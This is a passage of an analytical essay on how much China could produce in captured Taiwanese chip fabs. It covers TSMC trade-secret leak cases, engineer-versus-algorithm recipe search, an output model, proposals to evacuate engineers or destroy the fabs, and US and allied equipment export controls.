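Copy Exactly is good evidence that a company can move know-how that none of its staff could put into words. But Intel still relied on people. Engineers from the old and new lines inspected each other's work, and technicians had to do maintenance to the same standard, since Intel counted workmanship among the things that affect yield. The American battery maker A123 Systems also relied on experienced people when it used the method. According to the encyclopedia article *Copy Exactly!*, South Korean engineers who knew the process helped the company move production from South Korea to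 the United States.

In a captured fab the copying would already be complete, which would help the occupier for the first weeks or months. After that, every locally made hose or seal would be the kind of change that Intel forbade, and the occupier would have no original line to compare with. The best substitute would be TSMC's records of how each machine behaved before the war. Intel's copying method would also do little to help an occupier develop the next node. Intel never meant it for development, and its 10 nm process came about three years late despite it.

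### What insiders have copied

Insiders who steal documents presumably choose the ones they think are worth the risk. The best-documented recent case concerns TSMC's 2 nm process. Chen Li-ming, a yield engineer, left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential data from 2023 to 2025. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) reports that they opened files on their work laptops and he photographed the screens. Another employee, who had no access to the database, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's login and sent Chen photographs.

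The files included experimental results, key process settings and, according to TechNode (2025), mass-production tests of etching machines. Prosecutors quoted by Taipei Times (2025) said Chen copied the files to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines and qualify them for TSMC's 2 nm line. Investigators also found secrets about TSMC's 14 nm technology in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage, according to Hsieh and Wu (2026).

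A court convicted Chen in April 2026, and Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in July. Wu reports in *Ex-Tokyo Electron staffer handed 10-year sentence over TSMC leak* that the trial court found he had passed nothing to anyone outside Tokyo Electron and its subsidiary. It is not publicly known whether any Tokyo Electron machine improved as a result. The company already knew how to build etching machines and sold to TSMC, so it could have made good use of a few photographs of test results. A firm that had never built an etching machine would have learnt much less from them.

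In July 2026 prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents on manufacturing processes and materials. They allege that between May 2023 and February 2024 he and a Chinese national planned a materials analysis company in China that would recruit Taiwanese chip specialists. Liu's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* reports that he copied the documents to show Chinese investors and technical experts how much he knew. Prosecutors said TSMC recovered all of them before anyone in China could use them. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026) reports that in August they charged a former senior engineer at Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker, with secretly filming confidential information to get a well-paid job in China. If the prosecutors are right, both men took the information mainly to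 sell their own expertise.

TSMC has argued that a competitor with its files on a 0.13-micron process, a generation about 25 years old, could copy its success and greatly shorten the learning curve (Taiwan Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, *115年度刑營秘聲字第7號*, April 2026 order). TSMC had to show that the files were valuable to get the order, so it had reason to exaggerate, but it does go to court to protect them.

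Equipment makers guard documents on how their machines are built and tested. The files at issue in *114年度民聲字第2號*, a 2025 order by the 智慧財產及商業法院 in a suit brought by Lam Research, include engineering drawings of chamber parts, specifications and test procedures. Those drawings would be more useful than another set of recipes to a fab that had lost its suppliers, but TSMC probably doesn't have most of them.

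These cases are biased toward written knowledge, because a thief can photograph only what someone has written down. They show that documents are valuable to people who can already do most of the job, as Park's notes were to the Samsung veterans at CXMT. An occupier would get far more than any thief has taken, including the machines that the documents describe.

### Engineers against algorithms

If the files are incomplete, software might fill the gaps by finding good recipes itself. Lam Research tested this with a game, described in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023). The game simulated an etching step that cuts a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Players chose settings such as pressure, power and gas flow, and got back measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and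 measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. Players tried to reach the target shape for the least money. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003% chance of success.

Six process engineers with doctorates played the game, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress, and the best of them finished for $105,000. The engineers tried four recipes at a time on average, so that sum would pay for about 84 recipes.

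They competed against three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. The algorithms began with 32 random recipes and no information about etching, and each ran 100 times. The researchers then had the best engineer start the search and an algorithm finish it.

| Who searched for the recipe | Result |
|---|---|
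| Best engineer alone | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | Cheaper than the engineer in 13 of 300 attempts |
| One algorithm allowed to continue until it succeeded | $739,000 |
| Engineer first, best algorithm last | $52,000 (median, at the best moment for the handover) |

The engineers did best early because they knew some physics. There are many trillions of possible recipes, and someone who understands why a hole is too narrow at the bottom can ignore most of them. When the best engineer narrowed the search to a promising region, the chance that a random recipe would work rose ninety-fold, to 0.27%. Near the target, each change that corrected one measurement tended to spoil another. The engineers made slow progress there because they nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many at once. If the engineer handed over too soon, the algorithm had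 too little information and usually cost more than the engineer working alone. If the engineer handed over too late, each extra recipe they tried cost more than it saved.

The rules somewhat favoured the people, since each recipe cost $2,000 when an algorithm tried one at a time but $1,250 when an engineer ran a batch of four. The algorithms also did not use the pictures. On the other hand, a simulation has no worn parts or faulty measurements, which experienced engineers are presumably better at spotting.

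Kanarik and colleagues suggest that algorithms may do best from the start when a process only needs retuning, for example to match one chamber to another. A captured fab would need a lot of retuning. Its recipes would already be close to the target, and its archive would contain the kind of data that the engineer gave the algorithm. An occupier with good software might therefore handle ordinary drift with far fewer process engineers than TSMC employs.

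Finding recipes also seems to be a small part of the cost of a process. CXMT's plan for 18 nm DRAM had 615 steps. Nearly half of chipmaking steps use plasma, like the step in the game, so a similar process might have about 300 plasma steps. At $105,000 each, their recipes would cost about $32 million, roughly 3% of the 1.6 trillion won that Samsung spent on its 18 nm process. The comparison is crude because the game left out wages and treated the step as if no other step affected it. Presumably much of the rest of Samsung's spending went on making the steps work together, and a captured set of recipes would already include the results of that work.

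### AI in process development since 2025

Recent research has automated more of the separate tasks. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, a July 2025 review, reports that manufacturers widely use etching models fitted to data, although these models don't explain the physics. *AI-Assisted Composite Etch Model for MPT*, from December 2025, applies AI to multi-patterning, the technique SMIC depends on. On validation data, the model's typical prediction error grew from 1.50 nm after the first printing to 1.96 nm after the last etch. An error of 1.96 nm would be about 6% of the 32.5 nm pitch of SMIC's finest wires, and engineers would still have to check the predictions on wafers.

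*EPreNet*, an April 2026 paper on a neural network that predicts the shape an etch will leave, groups recent work on etching into recipe tuning, fault detection and shape prediction. It notes that most models are limited to key parameters. For EUV, *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a July 2026 review, proposes a system that would detect slow drift in the photoresist process and correct the settings in real time. Such a system would be very useful to an occupier without EUV specialists, but this one is only a design.

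Integration engineers must combine evidence from many manufacturing steps, so their work looks harder to automate. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* describes a system that combines machine learning with a language model to help these engineers interpret wafer maps, machine logs and images of defects. The paper illustrates the system with a typical diagnosis, which is weaker evidence than yield data from a fab would be. But TSMC and Lam Research have little reason to publish their best methods, so published papers probably understate what the companies can do.

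The algorithms in Lam's game also started with no knowledge of etching, whereas a language model in 2026 starts with most of what is in the textbooks and journals. Kanarik and colleagues expected that adding such knowledge would let engineers hand over to the computer earlier. The best engineer's advantage came from the early stage, so AI has probably removed much of that advantage since.

### Knowledge that nobody recorded

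Some people doubt that AI will absorb the rest. In *Academia x Industry*, a September paper from Meta, New York University and Stanford, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that chip organisations depend on knowledge that exists only in engineers' heads, such as why a team allowed an exception to a timing rule. When an engineer left, colleagues used to retain fragments of this knowledge from mentoring and joint debugging. If AI does the work instead and nobody has recorded the knowledge in a form it can use, they write, "no amount of model improvement can recover the lost expertise". They add that AI developers have far less data on chips than on software, because companies keep chip data behind confidentiality agreements and in formats that differ between vendors.

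Lee and colleagues write about chip design. The reason for a design decision is a fact about what somebody was thinking, so if nobody wrote it down, no experiment will reveal it. Many of the missing facts in a fab are physical. If the staff never recorded why a chamber sheds particles after cleaning, a new crew can run test wafers until it finds out, as the algorithm that spent $739,000 eventually found its recipe. An occupier could therefore often recover lost knowledge with time and wafers, and AI should reduce the amount of both needed. But the fab would still have unrecorded reasons of the kind Lee and colleagues describe, such as why an integration team accepted a film slightly thinner than the standard. A crew that "corrected" the film could ruin a product without knowing why.

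The shortage of data would also affect an occupier less than most AI developers, because the captured servers would hold data that companies normally keep from each other. Lee and colleagues want companies to record their engineers' knowledge in forms that AI can use. If TSMC does this well, it will be less vulnerable to losing its engineers, but more of its know-how will be in files that an army could seize. Those files would be more useful to an occupier than any number of photographed screens, though TSMC could delete them much faster than it could evacuate its engineers.

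## What China could produce in captured Taiwanese fabs

An occupier could use TSMC's files, machines and engineers only if they survived the fighting. Eyck Freymann, a Hoover Institution fellow who has written a book on defending Taiwan, said in an interview that fighting or sabotage would most likely destroy the fabs before the Chinese army could take them (Chandran, 2026, *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*). According to a 2022 column in Taiwan News, the occupier would also have to restore ports, power and water, and reopen the factories that test and package chips.

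The estimates below assume a more favorable case for China, in which it captures undamaged machines with their recipes and restores power and water within weeks. Some also assume that TSMC's staff and foreign suppliers remain, while others don't.

### The first days and months

Earthquakes regularly force TSMC to stop its fabs, inspect the machines and restart. After a magnitude 6.4 quake in January 2025, TSMC (2025) found no structural damage but scrapped some unfinished wafers. TechPowerUp's *Around 20,000 TSMC Wafers Reported Damaged by Earthquake* (2025) relays estimates of 10,000 to 20,000 wafers, the higher of which is about ten hours of the company's output. Normal production resumed within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025), and TSMC lost NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million). Fortune (2024) reported that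 after a stronger quake in April 2024, TSMC had 70% of its machines working again within ten hours and its EUV machines were undamaged. The company's Kumamoto fab in Japan took a week to recover from a magnitude 7.1 quake in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026).

Those fabs had their own staff and suppliers, and they stopped only briefly. A long power cut does more harm because dust and moisture get in once the pumps and air filters stop, and technicians have to clean and test the machines one by one. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, Samsung needed more than a month to get back to normal and estimated the damage at about 71,000 wafers. An occupier without Samsung's staff and suppliers would probably need several months.

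The occupier would also capture unfinished wafers. A wafer usually takes four to five months to become a finished product (Kwon and Hwang 2026, *TSMC 日 구마모토 강진 여파…삼성·SK 공급망도 촉각*). At that rate, a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month has 400,000 to 500,000 in progress. Finishing these would take about half as much material and machine time per wafer as making new ones, so a crew short of supplies should finish them first. But some steps must follow the previous one within hours, before exposed surfaces react with the air, and a long stoppage would ruin many of the wafers. TSMC's integration engineers would know which ones were worth saving.

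The long production time would also slow a new crew's learning. If the crew had to wait for finished chips, it could complete only two or three rounds of changes a year. Test structures on the wafer reveal some faults sooner, but not all of them.

Meanwhile, the fab would be using up its materials. Suppose it had enough for three months at full speed, or 300,000 wafers. A crew with 30% of TSMC's yield would get only as many good chips from that stock as TSMC's staff could get from 90,000 wafers. The crew couldn't save the materials until it was more skilled, because photoresist generally keeps for only months.

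### A model of monthly output

A simple formula combines these effects:

output = capacity × (the smaller of tools running and materials available) × relative yield

"Tools running" and "materials available" are shares of what the fab needs at full speed. The formula takes the smaller of the two because a fab with a fifth of its machines working needs only a fifth of its materials. Relative yield is the crew's yield divided by TSMC's. An output of 6,000 means as many good chips as TSMC would get from 6,000 wafers. The table is for a fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month, and every input is an assumption chosen to show how the parts interact.

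| Situation | Tools running (assumed) | Materials available (assumed) | Relative yield (assumed) | Monthly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and suppliers both gone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6,000 |
| Staff present, suppliers gone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Staff gone, suppliers present | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 27,000 |
| Staff and suppliers gone, 7 nm fab run by SMIC engineers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 35,000 |
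| Coerced takeover, most staff and all suppliers present | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 81,000 |

On these numbers, losing the suppliers is slightly worse than losing the staff, but small changes reverse that. If the staff stay and the suppliers leave, running more machines doesn't help by itself, because the shortage of materials still holds output at 20,000 wafers' worth. But if tools and materials both stay above 0.27, output is higher with the staff and no suppliers than with the suppliers and no staff. That would be the case in the early months, when the storerooms are full. With both at 0.9, TSMC's staff would make 90,000 wafers' worth and a new crew 27,000. The engineers would therefore matter most at first, and the suppliers more as stocks ran down.

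The ranking also depends on the size of the chip. Under the random-defect model, a relative yield of 0.3 for an 8 cm² AI processor implies that defect density rises from 0.1 to 0.25 per square centimetre. If it rose to 0.29 or more, losing the staff would be the worse loss even with the storerooms nearly empty. At 0.5, a fully supplied fab without its staff would make fewer than 4,000 wafers' worth of AI processors. The loss would be smaller if defects clustered or the design had spare cores. For a 1 cm² phone chip, a density of 0.25 would leave 86% of TSMC's yield and an output of 77,000 wafers' worth. Losing TSMC's engineers would therefore matter much less to an occupier who wanted phone chips than to one who wanted AI processors.

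The table could be much too optimistic about nodes that need EUV. A fab needs every kind of machine, so its tool score is that of the scarcest kind. If ASML shut down the EUV machines remotely, as Bloomberg's sources say it could, or their parts ran out, a 3 nm fab would make nothing even if every other machine worked and every engineer stayed on the job. The rows without suppliers would then be zero for 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. Production at 7 nm is more likely to continue because TSMC's first 7 nm process needs no EUV and runs on machines like SMIC's, but 0.6 and 0.5 are still guesses.

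At TSMC's normal yield, even 6,000 wafers a month would make about 2.1 million 8 cm² processors a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million processors with about as much silicon in each. But HBM would limit output, since even by the most generous estimate China will make enough in 2026 for only 600,000 processors. Capturing Micron's fabs in Taiwan could relieve part of that shortage, because Micron makes much of its advanced memory there, including HBM. China might seize those fabs too, according to Tom's Hardware, though they would have the same difficulties with staff and suppliers as TSMC's.

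### Later years

After the first year or two, China would get no new process nodes. It would capture TSMC's research fabs, because TSMC does most of its development in Taiwan, and in July 2026 Taiwan's government said it would work to keep the most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). But developing a new node takes machines that ASML, Applied Materials and others have not yet built, and the people who develop processes with those companies.

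A working 2 nm fab might stay close to the leading edge into the early 2030s, and it would be well ahead of SMIC's own processes. The Taiwan News column predicted that Samsung or Intel might overtake TSMC's captured technology by the time the fabs were running again. That now looks too quick, at least for 2 nm, because Intel's next process has reportedly slipped beyond 2030 and the rest of the world would be trying to advance without most of TSMC's researchers. An occupier would probably have problems with worn-out machines before the technology became obsolete.

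### Which engineers would stay

TSMC's fabs in Phoenix give a rough idea of how many people are essential. They depend on around 2,000 Taiwanese engineers and staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). TSMC originally announced a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month for its first fab there. If that capacity takes 2,000 experienced staff, 100,000 wafers a month would take 10,000, about a ninth of TSMC's workforce. Some of the 2,000 are training Americans or preparing later fabs, so the true number could be lower. It could also be higher, because engineers in Phoenix can ask colleagues in Taiwan for help.

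Foreign workers would probably leave first. Hassan Khan said in the ChinaTalk interview that many Taiwanese would find it hard to get out, while suppliers' employees born outside Taiwan would be willing to go and take their expertise to fabs elsewhere. Freymann expects many of TSMC's own engineers not to stay under Chinese rule. Collins and Erickson report in *Silicon Hegemon* (Baker Institute, Rice University, 2023) that many executives are American citizens or have American children.

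TSMC staff who stayed might not work well. Collins and Erickson argue that it is much harder to compel people to do a job well than to stop them from doing something, and that even a little "quiet quitting" could devastate TSMC's output. Small losses compound over hundreds of steps, so slightly careless work at each one could ruin a third of the chips. An occupier would also struggle to tell carelessness from bad luck, because only people who understand a process can judge whether someone else is running it properly. SMIC's engineers could supervise reluctant colleagues at 7 nm, but hardly at 3 nm.

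I expect most of the TSMC staff still in Taiwan would go back to work under Chinese control, but yields would fall a good deal on the largest chips. The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless conquerors can extract a great deal from industrial societies. Most workers in occupied Western Europe kept working during the Second World War because they needed wages and food. TSMC's employees also have families to support, and paying 90,000 people their current average of about $136,000 would cost China roughly $12 billion a year. Grudging work, however, does more harm to the production of AI processors than to the production of coal or steel.

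McKinney and Harris (2021) argue in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, that the United States and its allies should offer the essential engineers refuge and plan with Taiwan for a rapid evacuation. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a proposal to fly them out quietly if war looked imminent. Kumar (2026) writes in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* that the US government has considered plans to evacuate engineers or send troops to guard the fabs.

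Moving the engineers would be easy in peacetime. If 10,000 of them each took three relatives, they would fill about 130 aircraft with 300 seats each. Once a war had started, moving them might be impossible. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told McKinney and Harris that the army aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours, though this is one anonymous remark and many analysts expect Taiwan to hold out much longer. If Taiwan's government waited until it was certain of an invasion, the airports might already be closed. Moving the engineers earlier would cripple Taiwan's most important industry, perhaps over a false alarm.

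In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on protecting Taiwan's fabs, Yadav and Reason say they think an evacuation of engineers is unlikely for such reasons. It would work only if Taiwan resisted for long enough, if somebody had identified the right people, and if specialists from companies like SMIC could not replace them. They suggest Japan and South Korea as destinations, and doubt that all the engineers would return if Taiwan won. Identifying the right people may be the hardest part, since a list of famous names would have missed someone like Park, the integration engineer at CXMT.

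TSMC's expansion abroad is already slowly moving experienced staff to places such as Phoenix and Kumamoto, out of an occupier's reach. The company plans ten American plants at a cost of about $250 billion, according to *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026).

### A takeover without an invasion

China could get much more out of TSMC if the company's staff did not have to flee. Collins and Erickson imagine China holding live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months in 2027 while promising TSMC's customers and suppliers that their shipments are safe. Food and fuel run low in Taiwan, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51% of the company, which would cost $153 billion at that value, and promise safe sea and air routes once the deal closes.

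The fabs would never stop in this scenario, and the crucial decision would be whether the suppliers' governments cut them off. Collins and Erickson think America's allies, and powerful interests within the United States, might well refuse to cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC because their own economies would suffer too much. If they did refuse, output would be near the 81,000 in the table. Collins and Erickson call this a low-probability scenario, and they think an embargo on software and materials would remain possible. They recommend that Taiwan's government take a "golden share", which would let it veto a sale, and suggest giving employees shares that become void if China gains control.

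Beijing might not need to own TSMC. Freymann thinks China's coast guard could "quarantine" Taiwan by inspecting every ship leaving the port of Kaohsiung, so that TSMC would keep making chips but could export them only with China's consent. *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026), a paper published by Sandia, an American national laboratory, considers coercion short of war more likely than an invasion in the near future. It cites China's large exercises, which have mostly rehearsed surrounding the island and closing its ports, with less attention to landing troops. China may intend those exercises to mislead, but a blockade would also be easier to start and call off than an invasion.

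Even with cooperation, engineers would have weeks or months to leave on ordinary flights, and TSMC's customers might hesitate to send new designs to a Chinese-owned foundry. Chinese chip designers would also need a year or two to adapt their processors to TSMC's processes. But the skills, machines and supplies would still be in place, so neither know-how nor machinery would limit output much.

### The proposal to destroy the fabs

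Evacuation is only one part of McKinney and Harris's plan. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they want to make conquest unprofitable. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, and the United States and its allies would prepare sanctions. China depended heavily on imported chips, making only 6% of those it used in 2020. McKinney and Harris admit that the plan means preparing to destroy vital infrastructure at great economic cost, and that it will fail unless Beijing is certain Taiwan would carry out the threat.

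Elbridge Colby, whom President Trump later chose as the Pentagon's head of policy, also favoured destroying the fabs and thought the decision should not be left to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors 'destroying TSMC' fabs if China invades Taiwan*. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, compared the idea to Britain's attack on the French fleet in July 1940, which kept the ships out of German hands. The comparison also gives some support for leaving the decision to the owners, because French crews sank most of their remaining ships themselves when German troops reached Toulon in November 1942.

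Chan, of the US Air Force, replied in the same journal that losing the fabs would add little to what China would lose in any war over Taiwan. Cliff (2022) agrees in *Broken Nest*, a podcast on the dispute, pointing out that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy. He also thinks unification matters to China's leaders mostly as a symbol, so nobody can calculate what losses would deter them. But he considers the proposal worth taking seriously, since any added loss helps a little.

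Other critics worry about what the threat would do to Taiwan. Yadav and Reason think Beijing wouldn't believe it, because Taiwan would be wrecking its own economy while it still hoped to win. If the advice came from Washington, Taiwan might conclude that American help was not coming. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that talk of destruction helps Chinese propagandists. SOAS China Institute's *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (2023) supports this, describing how a disinformation campaign from China exploited the proposal. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan needs advanced chips to make its own missiles, and prefers a chip embargo on China.

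McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replied that deterrence works at the margin. He argues that China wanted Taiwan long before TSMC existed but hasn't invaded because the expected harm to China has outweighed the benefits, and that intact fabs add to the benefits. At least one prominent Chinese economist, Chen Wenling, called in 2022 for seizing TSMC. McKinney is most persuasive in answering the claim, which Taiwan's security chief has also made, that the fabs would be useless without foreign suppliers. He says such statements are almost invitations, since Chinese engineers would in time find a "good enough" solution, as they did with older lithography machines. He welcomes ASML's reported ability to shut down its machines remotely as a cleaner way to make the same threat.

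The table partly supports both sides. At 7 nm, where SMIC's engineers know the machines, McKinney is probably right that an occupier with several years could make good use of the fabs. At 3 nm and 2 nm, the suppliers' withdrawal might be enough by itself to prevent that. The threat would do little about a forced sale or a quarantine, because there would be no invasion to trigger it, and those are the cases in which China could get the most chips from Taiwan.

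### What China could carry away

If the captured fabs couldn't run, China might move their equipment to the mainland. McKinney has argued that captured EUV machines would help China develop its own, according to The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant*. They would be especially useful to the team in Shenzhen, because they contain the finished Zeiss mirrors that its prototype lacks. However, no one would learn how to polish more mirrors just by having a set, and an EUV machine moved without ASML's engineers might no longer print.

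The immersion DUV machines would probably be more useful in the first few years. SMIC already runs and maintains similar ones, and TSMC has newer models than ASML is allowed to sell to China. Fifty captured machines could support about 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, by the same arithmetic used earlier for SMIC. That is at least five times what Nikkei's sources think all Chinese fabs now make at 7 nm and below. SMIC would still need enough etching and deposition machines to process that many wafers.

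China might also recruit from TSMC's fab in Nanjing, which has run for years and employs mainland engineers who already know how the company works, though on older processes. TSMC has tried to keep its secrets from them. Kumar describes a dedicated encrypted line that sends the most sensitive data from servers in Taiwan in a form that works only once. The Nanjing staff could help run TSMC's older fabs, and an occupation of Taiwan would put those servers under the Chinese government too.

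### What the rest of the world would lose

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips. Schell, Diamond and Ellis write in the introduction to a Hoover Institution study that these and Taiwan's older chips supply almost 40% of the computing power the world adds each year. Freymann says TSMC makes 99% of the chips used to train frontier AI models. ChinaTalk guessed in its 2022 introduction to the Breckenfeld interview that chip production might fall to early-2000s levels for about 15 years. That looks too pessimistic now that TSMC has fabs in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel sell 2 nm-class chips.

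China would suffer as well, since its companies buy Taiwanese chips. But a Hoover Institution chapter argues that Beijing might accept this harm, especially if China ended up as the world's leading chipmaker. For AI, that argument is somewhat persuasive even if the captured fabs never ran again. Huawei's processors for 2026 have about a twenty-sixth of the total computing power of Nvidia's. If Taiwan's output disappeared and fabs elsewhere could make only a tenth of Nvidia's chips, the gap would shrink to less than threefold.

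That calculation is too favorable to China, because sanctions after an invasion would also hit SMIC's supplies and Huawei's foreign HBM, and American companies would keep the chips they had already installed. But by Epoch AI's estimates, about a million of Huawei's 1.5 million processors for 2026 need no foreign HBM, because 750,000 use slower Chinese memory and 240,000 use Chinese HBM. SMIC has also had years to stockpile parts. A war could therefore improve China's position in AI even if it left China with no working Taiwanese fabs.

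## What the answer means for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

Governments that want to regulate AI have a peacetime interest in the same few fabs. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring or controlling access to AI chips and the means of making them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why this could work. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects. Training a leading model takes thousands of them in a data centre that uses a great deal of power, so officials can find the data centre. They can also keep chips from a particular buyer, count chips and add up their computing power. They would have to deal with only a handful of companies, because few firms design AI chips, make them or build EUV machines.

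Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register that would track each advanced AI chip from the fab to the data centre. The register would fail if someone made chips and never entered them. They think anyone building a fab for such "ghost chips" would struggle to get near the state of the art. To catch existing fabs that under-report, inspectors could fit instruments to the machines or look for undeclared purchases of materials.

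Their argument holds whatever the reason a new fab is so hard to build. But a government planning controls for the next ten years needs to know the reason, because it determines what would end the concentration of production.

### What keeps the number of chipmakers small

If machinery is the binding constraint, controls on equipment account for most of the controls' effect, and ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is more useful to a regulator than anything inside TSMC. Advanced chip production would then stay concentrated until China built its own EUV machines. At 7 nm, the concentration would weaken earlier, as Chinese immersion machines let more fabs reach that generation.

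If know-how is the binding constraint, a smuggled machine would do little harm, but the departure of an experienced team could do a lot. ASML denies the American suspicion that one of its EUV machines reached China. Suppose one did, and that it printed 110 wafers an hour around the clock, half the advertised speed of ASML's current standard model. If each wafer needed 20 EUV layers, the machine could finish about 4,000 wafers a month. Under the random-defect model, a team with a mature defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre would get about 1.4 million working 8 cm² processors a year, nearly as many as Huawei will make in 2026. A team with a density of 0.5 would get about 57,000. Regulators should therefore worry most about a machine and an experienced team arriving in the same place.

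If the supplier network is the reason, restricting service and parts is the strongest control. A ban on servicing also reduces the value of machines a country already has, while a ban on sales affects only future purchases. Suppliers can withdraw within days, as they did at Fujian Jinhua.

For SMIC, the evidence favours machinery as the binding constraint until about 2030 at densities beyond its N+3 process. China's existing machines are good enough for 7 nm, so the premise of compute governance has already failed to a small extent. Huawei's processors for 2026 have under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, but any register that the United States and its allies kept without China would not include them.

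### The controls in force

The United States introduced its main controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and extended them in October 2023 and December 2024. American firms need a licence to supply or service equipment for Chinese fabs that make advanced logic or memory chips. The December 2024 round added about 140 companies to the Entity List, controlled 24 types of equipment and three software tools, and restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory for the first time.

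The Dutch government keeps EUV machines out of China. Since 2023 it has also required licences for ASML's better immersion machines, and it later added older immersion models and some measuring equipment. Japan has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023. *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules name China as a country of concern, and that Japan keeps no list of banned customers. Unlike the United States, its allies don't apply their rules beyond their borders, so a company in an allied country could keep trading with China through a subsidiary abroad.

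Withholding EUV has had the clearest effect, since SMIC's progress slowed at the point where its competitors began using EUV. The HBM controls have probably had the next largest effect, because memory is currently the tighter limit on Huawei's AI processors. The effect of the other rules is harder to see. According to CSIS, in early 2023 YMTC was laying off a tenth of its staff, and SMIC warned that mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant might start one or two quarters late. Both companies have since recovered. Analysts expected the Japanese rules to slow Chinese production even at 14 and 28 nm, but those rules came into force in the same year as the Dutch ones, so their effects are hard to separate.

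Chinese chipmakers used the months before the Dutch and Japanese rules took full effect to buy machines. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024. ASML expects it to be about 20% this year, although part of that fall is due to the AI boom increasing sales elsewhere.

### The MATCH Act and servicing

ASML still services the machines it has sold to Chinese customers. A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would end that servicing, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*. Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that its main provisions would ban sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China, write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies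 into law, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own rules to their companies' products. A summary from the office of Senator Ricketts, a sponsor, names Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC among the five and says the bill covers servicing and technical support as well as exports (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The sponsors complain that allied companies now fill the orders that American firms must refuse.

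Lobbyists have already weakened the bill. As introduced, it would also have banned sales to China of cryogenic etching machines, which cut very deep holes at low temperature, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Within two weeks lawmakers had dropped the country-wide ban on those machines and softened the language on servicing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, and supporters later tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* reported on 8 December 2026 that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the text was too broad and might be delayed until 2027.

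Only a servicing ban could reduce what SMIC makes today, but a sales ban could do more to limit capacity over several years. As an invented example, suppose China's advanced fabs have 100 immersion machines and would otherwise buy 20 more each year, giving them 160 after three years. A sales ban would leave them with 100, 60 fewer. If a servicing ban also reduced their remaining capacity by 15% each year, they would have the equivalent of 61 machines, a further loss of 39. If their own technicians could hold the reduction to 5% a year, the further loss would be 14. YMTC's experience since 2022 suggests that Chinese fabs can keep many American machines running, though lithography machines are harder to maintain than etching machines.

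The 150 days could also backfire by giving China time to stock up on machines. At its usual rate of about 130 immersion machines a year, ASML would finish about 53 in that time. If a third of them went to China, and each could support 2,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, they would add about 36,000 wafers a month of capacity. That is more than Nikkei's sources think all Chinese fabs now make at 7 nm and below. New orders would take longer than 150 days to fill, but ASML could speed up existing ones.

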